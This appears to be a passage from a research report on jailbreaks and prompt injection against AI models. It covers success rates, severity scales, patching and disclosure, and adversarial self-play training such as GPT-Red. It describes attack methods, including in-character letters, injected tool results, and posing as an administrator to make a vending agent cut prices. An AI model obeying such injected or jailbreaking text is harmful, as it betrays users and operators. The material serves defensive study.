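Several of these categories include manipulation, and each model was weak on a different kind. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time for psychological manipulation, the highest rate in any of the study's 55 subcategories. Opus 4.8 did worst on a subcategory that combines phishing with ransomware, at 26.7%, so the rate for phishing alone could be quite different. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

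The 45.6% figure also depends on how the judges treated educational answers. Franco read a small sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed jailbreaks and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. One reply opened with a refusal to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics for the user "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the user still gets the list. But a charity might publish a similar list for victims. The researcher who checked the SimulaMet swarm's results treated educational content with warnings as harmless. Neither rule is clearly wrong, because the harm depends on who reads the list and why.

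Attacks on Fable 5 had a low overall success rate partly because the model returned text on only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only attempts that returned text, TAP succeeded at similar rates against Opus 4.8 (10.1%), Fable 5 (9.7%) and Fable 5.1 (12.1%). PAP's success rates still differed widely, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%, respectively. A developer would reasonably count an empty reply as a successful defence, but frequent empty replies may also mean that the model refuses more legitimate requests, which Franco did not test.

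Part of the decline in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be due to the newer attacker that Franco used against Fable 5.1. But a better attacker would not easily explain why Fable 5.1 did slightly better on child safety and much worse on persuasion, so some of the decline is probably real. The ranking also depends on how many judges have to agree. If all five must agree, the overall rates fall to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, 0.8% for Fable 5 and 4.1% for Fable 5.1. If one is enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the least robust of the three. Nobody has checked a large sample of the replies by hand.

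### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published on 1 December 2025, Davies said the institute took about five hours to find one for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other harmful content on the same model. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

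Davies also compared two models released six months apart. Finding a bypass took about ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second. In its summary of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, the UK AI Security Institute describes a 40-fold increase in bypass time for biological misuse. The newer result for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, concerns cybersecurity, where the institute often needed only hours to find a bypass.

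Davies calls time a rough measure. It depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge. The ten-minute result for the older model came from a public attack the team already knew. The institute had still found a jailbreak for every model it had tried.

### Whether investment explains the gap

Davies argues that most of the improvement came from companies' targeted investment in safeguards rather than from more capable models. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). The 30-fold difference between biology and other content also supports the argument, because the model was the same in both cases.

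Anthropic's test with 10,000 prompts is the clearest evidence that safeguards can make a large difference. Adding only classifiers to a model cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The test shows that a gap of that size can arise without any change in capability, but it does not show that investment caused the differences between companies or subjects.

Timm and colleagues' cost estimates provide the best comparison across subjects. For Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least 86 times as much in biology as in explosives. The judge missed a large share of the successes in biology, which made universal jailbreaks harder to detect there. But it also missed 27% of the successes in explosives, where the team still found universal jailbreaks.

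Grok also improved unevenly. An expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in each of the other four subjects. Work aimed at biology would explain this pattern better than a general increase in capability, though the study does not report what the developer changed.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have reached their current position through similar work. In autumn 2025, FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reported critical vulnerabilities in the misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and Opus 4, including safeguards against weapons requests. By July 2026, after both companies had worked on layered safeguards for more than a year, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in either company's newest model. The methods may have differed, so these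 results suggest progress but don't measure it.

None of these sources measures investment directly in money or staff time. Their claims about investment rest on the safeguards that companies describe or on the results themselves, which risks circular reasoning. Results also depend on the subject. OpenAI has worked hard on both biology and cybersecurity and uses the same monitor design for each, but the monitor misses more of the cyber cases. Some of that gap would probably remain however much a company spent, because legitimate and harmful cyber requests look so alike.

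Investment in safeguards therefore seems to explain much of the difference between companies and some of the difference between subjects. Spending more on classifiers that check content would probably help less against manipulation than it has against biological weapons. Spending on recognising how accounts use the text might help more, but Franco and Timm and colleagues tested only single conversations, so their results cannot show whether it would.

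## How a reported bypass becomes a patch

A developer that learns of a bypass has to work out why it succeeds, decide how urgently to fix it, and stop it without blocking too much legitimate use. Software companies do much the same with security flaws, though a jailbreak is harder to reproduce and trace to a cause.

### From report to diagnosis

Suppose a tester tells the library assistant's developer that the assistant named the murderer in a letter to an aunt. A useful report contains the whole conversation, the model version, the date, the settings and the number of attempts that failed. A screenshot of the letter alone would show that something went wrong, but the developer might not be able to reproduce the failure.

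The developer then tries to reproduce the result. If the prompt works 20% of the time, ten attempts will all fail in about 11% of cases, and a developer who stopped there would dismiss a real problem. The developer needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The developer also checks the logs to see how each layer responded, because a letter that the monitor judged harmless needs a different repair from one that the monitor never saw.

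Removing parts of the prompt one at a time helps locate the weakness. If the assistant still names the murderer without the aunt in the prompt, but not when it writes in its own voice, the problem probably lies in writing in character. An earlier report about a letter to a former colleague then looks like a duplicate, and the developer can fix both together.

OpenAI sorted the candidate jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in two stages. A universal jailbreak first had to produce prohibited content on several test requests, graded against detailed criteria for cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI treated this as a rough filter, then tried the remaining attacks on CyberGym and on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test described earlier. It gave the highest priority to attacks that kept working through long agentic tasks.

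### The draft severity scale

A developer with 50 open reports needs some way to rank them, and a government that hears of a jailbreak needs to know whether it is an emergency. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with industry partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

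- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
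- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score 0.

The assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level. They may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a single output is very dangerous, if the weakness will take a long time to repair, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unrepaired one.

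If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Riegler and colleagues count the gain as zero only if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent software around it and no extra expert input. This prevents someone from excusing a serious jailbreak on the grounds that a team of specialists could eventually have done the same work.

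A hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find serious flaws in home router software. In March, no other tool can find these flaws. The jailbreak works on many types of flaw and takes little skill to use, but a tester spent months finding it and has told only the model's developer. In May, someone posts it online. In September, another company releases a free model that finds the same flaws on request.

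| Date | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 4 | High | High | 0 | The total sets the minimum level |
| May | 4 | High | High | Full score | The total rises, so the level rises or stays the same |
| September | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

The jailbroken model behaves the same way throughout. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would add no capability. A rating of CJS-0 therefore does not mean that the public is safe. Router owners are probably worse off in September than in March, but this jailbreak is no longer the reason.

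Because of the gate, a jailbreak with high scores on the other three axes could jump several levels at once if its capability gain rises from 0 (no gain) to 1 (a small gain). People are likely to disagree about which of those two scores is right. In the dispute behind the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5, Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same simple flaws without a bypass, which would make the score 0. An assessor could test such a claim by giving the same code to several other models, with the same tools and time limit.

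0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, sets out a different scale in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, with scores from 0 to 10. Up to four points depend on how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, up to three on how flexible it is across subjects, and up to three on how dangerous its outputs are. The formula has no separate term for what an attacker could get elsewhere, so a jailbreak that worked on every model but revealed only what any scanner can find might score well with 0DIN and still be rated CJS-0.

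The Anthropic scale was still a draft in July, and Riegler and colleagues considered it an open question whether it would become a standard independent of any one company. On 10 November 2026, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. The Forum's factors, which include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, overlap heavily with those in Anthropic's draft. This overlap suggests some agreement on what to measure, but the Forum's system is still a proposal, and two assessors could reach different ratings using the same factors.

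### Choosing which layer to repair

The developer then decides where to stop the attack. The main options differ in how quickly they work, how much they cover and whom they burden.

| Repair | Speed | Breadth | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier update | Fast, because the main model stays the same | Attacks that resemble the new training examples, for every user | Blocks harmless requests that resemble the attack |
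| Policy change | Fastest where a monitor follows written rules | Everything the rule covers, if the monitor recognises it | Large if the rule is broad |
| Account enforcement | Fast once the system has identified an account | Everything that user tries, but nobody else's attempts | Falls heavily on a few people |
| Retraining | Slowest | Potentially the widest, including attacks nobody has reported | May change refusals on unrelated subjects |

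A classifier update is often the first choice for fixing a serious bypass. Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 less than three weeks after the US government's order. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A classifier therefore works better alongside account enforcement, which can close the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt.

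Google has said that repairing a whole class of jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper dispute this, because some methods can block a class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both may be right, since a classifier can quickly stop attacks that resemble those examples while the underlying weakness takes much longer to remove.

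A policy change can be even faster. OpenAI includes its rules for when an agent must ask for confirmation in the instructions it sends with each conversation, partly so that it can update them quickly. Policies can also become looser. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to allow some searches for software flaws that other models can already find, because defenders need them, so a user who gets help with such a search has not bypassed a safeguard.

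Account enforcement suits harmful projects that an attacker has split into innocent-looking parts. But OpenAI calls it a coarse tool and accepts that its automated systems will flag some valuable defensive work. OpenAI may invite the people doing that work to apply for trusted access instead of banning them.

Every repair that blocks content also changes which harmless requests are blocked. Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Safeguards can also considerably lower a model's performance outside the area they are meant to cover. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench,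 a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Even a low error rate can block many legitimate requests. Suppose a patch stops 50 attacks a day but also blocks one in 10,000 of ten million ordinary requests. It would then block 1,000 legitimate requests a day, or 20 for each attack it stops. That may be justified if the attacks seek help with a biological weapon, but it may not be if they only seek the ending of a novel.

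Some systems reduce this drawback by sending a blocked request to a weaker model, which attackers can then target too. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the 5.1 models ran on this fallback model. A developer that patches only the main model could therefore leave the fallback open to attack.

A developer can repair only the defence layers it already has. If its only protection is trained refusal, it has to choose between retraining the model and banning users. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other leading developers already use.

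### Repairing one attack or a whole family

Once the patch is in place, the developer runs the original attack again, then a set of variants. For the library assistant, these might include a diary entry, a police report, a letter in Welsh and the same letter about another novel. If the patch stops the letters but not the diary entry, it covers only one form of the attack. The developer should hold back some variants while building the patch, because a classifier trained on all of them may only have memorised them. The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a letter in which the detective discusses the weather, because a patch that blocks these is too broad.

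The outside tests of GPT-5.6 show how difficult the larger repair is. Four private red-teaming organisations started on 3 June 2026 and tested the model for more than a month before its launch on 9 July. They combined human experts with automated methods, and many of the testers knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards from several earlier launches. OpenAI calls their grey-box access unprecedented. It changed its policies and safeguards in response throughout the period, and reports that it mitigated all of these testers' findings before launch.

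OpenAI also improved the system in response to the UK AI Security Institute's reports, but the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's abilities on public hacking tests. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

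That expectation suggests that at least some of the repairs stopped the reported attacks but not similar ones. If a repair blocked a whole family of attacks, testers should have to look elsewhere and usually take longer to find the next bypass. OpenAI does not publish how long each round took or how many families the bypasses belonged to, so outsiders cannot check for this pattern. The expectation also has other explanations, since the institute's testers learned more about the target each time and their grey-box access helped them adapt to repairs.

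OpenAI's prompt-injection tests give clearer evidence of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every known attack that arrived through connectors, which link the model to outside services. It resisted 91.0% of stronger attacks that used largely the same format but targeted web search and calls to other software. A developer that looked only at the first result might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

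Patching FAR.AI's 385 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 one at a time could take hundreds of repairs, and an attacker could generate new variants faster than the developer removed the old ones. The jailbreaks use at most 23 techniques, so repairing those instead would be a finite job, though each repair would be harder.

### Repairing the condition behind the attack

Automated attackers usually store the prompts that worked. When an old prompt fails on a new version of the model, the developer cannot tell whether the weakness is gone or only that wording has stopped working. *Agent Hacks Agents*, from July 2026, describes a system, AHA, that stores explanations instead of prompts.

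Each explanation, or vulnerability concept, describes how an attack works, the condition that makes it possible, an example, the resulting harm and the evidence that would disprove it. For the library assistant, the concept might be that the rule against revealing endings stops applying when the assistant writes in character, because nothing checks the finished letter. If the developer found that a working check had passed the letter, the explanation would be wrong and adding a check would not help.

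AHA runs a repeated experiment. One agent commits to an explanation before a second agent designs the attack, so that the system cannot invent a reason for a success afterwards. The system then runs the attack, and a third agent compares the target's actions with the explanation. AHA accepts a concept only if at least three tests have confirmed it, at least one of those tests was a successful attack, and

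(confirmations + 1) ÷ (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

A concept with three confirmations can be kept after one refutation but not after two. Every ten rounds, a critic agent looks for gaps in coverage, weak explanations and attacks that merely exploit the judge. Removing the critic lowered the success rate during discovery only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by 17.8 percentage points. This suggests that a system can keep finding attacks while learning much less that it can reuse.

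The targets were two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models from Chinese companies. AHA found 117 concepts, which the researchers grouped into eight families. In the final test, each method had one attempt at every new case and received no feedback. The table gives success rates averaged over the agents and models.

| Benchmark | AHA | Best competing method | Benchmark's own published attacks |
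|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 76.1% | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| DTap | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

AHA beat the best competing method by 14.2 points on average, which shows that explanations can be reused on cases the system has not seen. But the published attacks also did better on average than any competing search method, and about as well as AHA on DTap, though each was written for its particular case. Some of AHA's lead may also come from using stronger models in its discovery phase. It used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the competing methods developed their attacks with Qwen 3.7 Max.

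AHA also links concepts when one supplies a condition that another needs. Combining linked concepts produced stronger attacks on AgentHazard and DTap, two of the three scenarios. Two weaknesses that look minor in separate reports may therefore deserve a higher rating together, which the draft severity scale allows.

The most useful result for repair came when the researchers patched the conditions that enabled the attacks, which cut the success rate on AgentHazard by 41.11 percentage points. The patches beat the strongest general defence by an average of 14.44 points. This is good evidence for repairing causes, though about 35% of attacks still worked if the fall started from the 76.1% in the table. An attacker who knew about the patches might also succeed more often than one using concepts discovered before the patches existed. The targets were coding agents running open models, so the result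 may not carry over to universal jailbreaks against a full safeguard stack.

### Keeping old repairs in place

A patch can disappear when the developer releases a new model. If the repair was in an activation classifier, for example, the developer has to repeat it in the new model's classifier. The developer therefore re-runs old attacks on each new version, a check called a regression test.

The test should also cover harmless requests, because improving how a model handles harmful requests often worsens how it handles harmless ones, and vice versa. On OpenAI's biology set, the share of benign requests that the model answered rose from 91.7% with GPT-5.5 to 98.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of safe responses to severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. Developers should know when they are making this trade-off, though many would accept it, especially with a monitor behind the model.

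Old attacks also become less useful as a test once a model resists all of them, because rerunning them can then only show whether the model has got worse. Contests can supply new attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from 19 public competitions to test new models from many developers. The company keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, since a model trained on those prompts could pass without being any more robust.

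After release, the developer watches real traffic for the bypass and anything similar. OpenAI keeps a rapid response team. Monitoring is harder when the developer has agreed not to keep a business customer's conversations, because misuse may be visible only across many requests. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of a system for such customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system flags patterns of misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

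### Reporting a bypass privately

This work can't start until the developer hears about the bypass, and many outsiders have no good way to report one. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark a reply as unsafe but not describe the technique behind it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

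To take part in OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons bounty, a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no fixed end. The researcher cannot see the criteria the company uses to grade the find. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. Secrecy is reasonable while an attack still works, but an indefinite ban keeps the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

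It may also leave other companies exposed, because attacks often transfer between models and the agreements do not clearly let a researcher warn a second developer about a jailbreak that works on its model too. The Frontier Model Forum has an arrangement for its members to share such information, but outsiders do not know how much the members use it.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, run through the bounty platform HackerOne, is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing. A skilled researcher may have to choose between a paid programme that requires silence and this unpaid one, while a criminal buyer would offer money without requiring silence.

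Gleave and Barton-Cooper would keep only full prompts and harmful outputs secret, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer at once and publish statistics on repair times. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models and would benefit from more openness, but software security already has a similar institution in the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. No single company can suppress a flaw reported through it. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers do not have to respond to these reports.

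### Public contests

Contests attract people who might never apply to a private programme. The best performer in Gray Swan's original contest, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the company's Arena, contestants try to make AI models break their rules. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a competition on indirect prompt injection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes.

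The public contests use only models with safeguards, in simulated environments that Gray Swan monitors for escapes. A person must supervise each agent, and contestants who ignore an agent's misbehaviour lose their place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for the developers, sometimes on models without safeguards. Only people whom Gray Swan has vetted and who have signed non-disclosure agreements can take part in these.

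A contest gives developers many independent attempts and a shared set of rules, which makes models easier to compare. But it tests only the scenarios the organisers build, and it depends on having enough skilled people. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents take more technical knowledge than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. Partly for that reason, the company has added training for beginners.

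### Publishing attack tools and outputs

Some researchers publish without telling the developer first. Dreadnode did so with its study of Meta's Llama Scout, in which an agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The study published the model's outputs verbatim, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Dheekonda, one of the study's authors, told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta and that the work was meant mainly for awareness and research demonstration. He had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks.

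Dheekonda defends publication on the grounds that the techniques were already public, and that organisations are in more danger if they cannot test their own systems before an attacker does. This argument has some merit, because a published tool lets small companies run tests they could not otherwise afford and lets other researchers check a claimed success rate. Publication can also force a developer to act after it has ignored private reports.

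The case against publishing is that a tool can make known techniques much easier to use. Dheekonda accepts that work that once required programming skill now takes less effort, for attackers as well as defenders. On the draft severity scale, publishing a secret technique would move its discoverability score from the lowest to the highest, and automating it would probably raise its score for ease of weaponisation too. If the developer has not yet fixed the flaw, everyone who reads the paper has an attack that works until the fix is made.

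The case for publishing is stronger for some parts of a study than for others. Success rates and general descriptions of a weakness help buyers and policymakers, and rarely help an attacker much. Tools and full prompts help both sides, so it makes sense to withhold them until the developer has had time to fix the weakness. Publishing harmful outputs verbatim is the hardest to justify, because a few experts can check them privately and other readers need only the experts' conclusions.

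Prior notice would have helped less with Llama Scout than with a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because Meta cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. Companies that offer the model to the public could still have used the warning to add a classifier or a monitor before the paper appeared.

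## Retraining models on the attacks that agents find

Retraining is the slowest way to repair a bypass, but it may also stop attacks that nobody has reported. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer collects attacks that worked on a model, runs them again during training, and rewards the model for handling them properly. The result depends on what the model learns from these attacks. After training on 5,000 letters that named a murderer, the library assistant might have learned to keep the secret whenever it writes in character, or it might only have learned to be suspicious of letters.

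### What each side gains

The rewards are easiest to explain for prompt injection. In the earlier example, an AI assistant summarises a page of book reviews that contains a hidden line telling it to recommend a particular novel. Let *S* be 1 if the assistant follows the hidden line and 0 if it doesn't. Let *V* be 1 if the attack kept to the rules of the test, and *T* be 1 if the assistant finished the summary. In their simplest form, the rewards are

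attacker's reward = *V* × *S*

defender's reward = *T* × (1 − *S*)

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use this reward for the defender, and Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe similar rewards for both sides. For a valid attack, there are four possible outcomes:

| What the assistant does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the summary and ignores the hidden line | 0 | 1 |
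| Writes the summary and recommends the novel | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends the novel without writing the summary | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses to read the page | 0 | 0 |

The last row discourages blanket refusal, because an assistant that refused every page would avoid following hidden instructions but never earn a reward.

The validity condition stops the attacker from winning in ways that a real attacker could not, such as editing the assistant's own instructions. Wallace and colleagues also use it to reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the model to transform it. For example, if a reader types the murderer's name and asks for it in Welsh, the assistant's answer reveals nothing the reader didn't already know.

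In a jailbreak, the user's request is itself the attack, so the defender should refuse it. A defender trained only on harmful requests would do best by refusing everything. To prevent this, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts half of its training conversations from harmless requests. The attacker rewrites these to look suspicious and earns a reward if the defender refuses them.

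### Training both sides at once

Once a model resists every attack in a fixed collection, it can't learn any more by training on them. In self-play, the attacker and defender train at the same time, so the attacker has to find new attacks whenever the defender improves.

Liu and colleagues prove that if self-play reached a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, every reply would be safe by the standard of the judge that scores it. The defender tries to raise the score, and the attacker tries to lower it. A plain refusal always scores zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing everything. If some prompt could get a reply that scored below zero, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But the judge may be wrong, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely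 to reach an exact equilibrium.

Training can instead cycle through the same attacks. If the library assistant learns to resist letters, the attacker might switch to questions in Welsh. The assistant might then forget how to resist letters while it learns to handle Welsh, and the attacker can switch back. Both sides would seem to improve in every round without making overall progress. Developers can check for this by testing new attackers on old defenders. When Wallace and colleagues did this, later attackers were almost always better against every version of the defender, which suggests that their attackers had not forgotten much.

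Training can also become too narrow. In early experiments with only one defender, Wallace and colleagues' attackers often settled on a small class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths made the attackers look for each one's weakness. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender. They found that 86.3% of the attacks on the fixed defender used the same tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

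### Self-play tested on unseen attackers

Liu and colleagues trained one model as both attacker and defender, then tested it against three attack methods not used in training. Two of these, PAIR and X-Teaming, appeared earlier in this report. The third, AutoDAN, uses optimisation to search for a better prompt. The table shows attack success rates before and after self-play for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models.

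| Model size (parameters) | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| 7 billion | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| 14 billion | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Retraining made the models more robust to new attackers, but it helped more against PAIR than against X-Teaming. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% of its original value. X-Teaming's fell by 9% to 30%, and it still succeeded on most requests. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that each training game consisted of one prompt and one reply, while X-Teaming works over several turns. These results are from small models.

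Self-play also did better overall than training on a fixed set of attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the largest model's failure rate was 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play.

The effect on over-refusal was small for this model. After training, it answered 96.3% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, compared with 95.6% before. On harmless requests disguised to look like jailbreaks, the rate fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate on the disguised requests fell further, from 98.4% to 93.6%, and it fell to 52.8% when the model was trained without private reasoning before each reply. A competing method, latent adversarial training, made Llama refuse nearly all harmful requests, but it also cut the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding requests that Llama answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

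Besides causing refusals, retraining can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. When the largest Qwen model trained only on the game, its win rate against GPT-4o in ordinary conversation fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding ordinary conversations to the training raised the win rate to 38.1% but reduced the gain in safety.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which it trained with self-play on a much larger scale. GPT-Red is a single attacker rather than a team. Wallace and colleagues trained it from GPT-5.5 with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. They describe this as the largest safety training run ever documented for a language model.

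Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a user's emails, and a defender chosen from a varied group. The system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few unprivileged files. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When GPT-Red submits a final version, the system checks that the attack is valid and inserts it. The defender then continues with the task, and the system rewards both sides.

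GPT-Red often has access to more information than a customer would, including the defender's full record of actions and how likely the defender was to write each word. Revising attacks also helps. In a separate test, an attacker without this training succeeded more often when it revised its attack from one query to the next than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

The training used both prompt injections and jailbreaks, but most of the published results are about injection. Wallace and colleagues also used a smaller defender to compare self-play with training against attackers that did not learn. The defenders that faced learning attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

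### How good an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026) compares the system with human testers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-Red's training did not include these scenarios or goals.

Being able to test drafts explains some of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could query the target. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. But GPT-5.1 was already an old model, and the contest set the scenarios in advance. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

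OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red's goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a close simulation, then achieved all three goals against the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. This shows that its attacks can work outside the training environment, though few outsiders would have such a good simulation to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested at the time of the announcement.

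In another test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The training may therefore help most against targets that resist simpler methods.

### What GPT-5.6's low failure rates cover

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning, had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Not all of this improvement came from GPT-Red, because earlier models in the series had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors.

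These results also come from among the easier tests. Indirect injections succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The table lists both rates alongside results from other tests of GPT-5.6.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | Attempts |
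| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% | Attempts |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | 0% | Attacks, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and unfamiliar tasks | About 11% to 50% | Attacks |
| Gray Swan's contest attacks from 2026 | 27.0% | Scenarios, with up to 15 attempts each |

The fourth row shows results from the hardest of OpenAI's own tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some groups of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Grading errors may account for some of the failures. People had written the human attacks for older models and nobody adapted them to GPT-5.6, so the zero for those attacks is less impressive than it looks.

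GPT-Red's 84% success rate is the share of scenarios in which it found a working attack, while the 3.77% rate is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The two figures therefore can't be used as a before-and-after comparison. At 3.77% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have about a 54% chance of at least one success.

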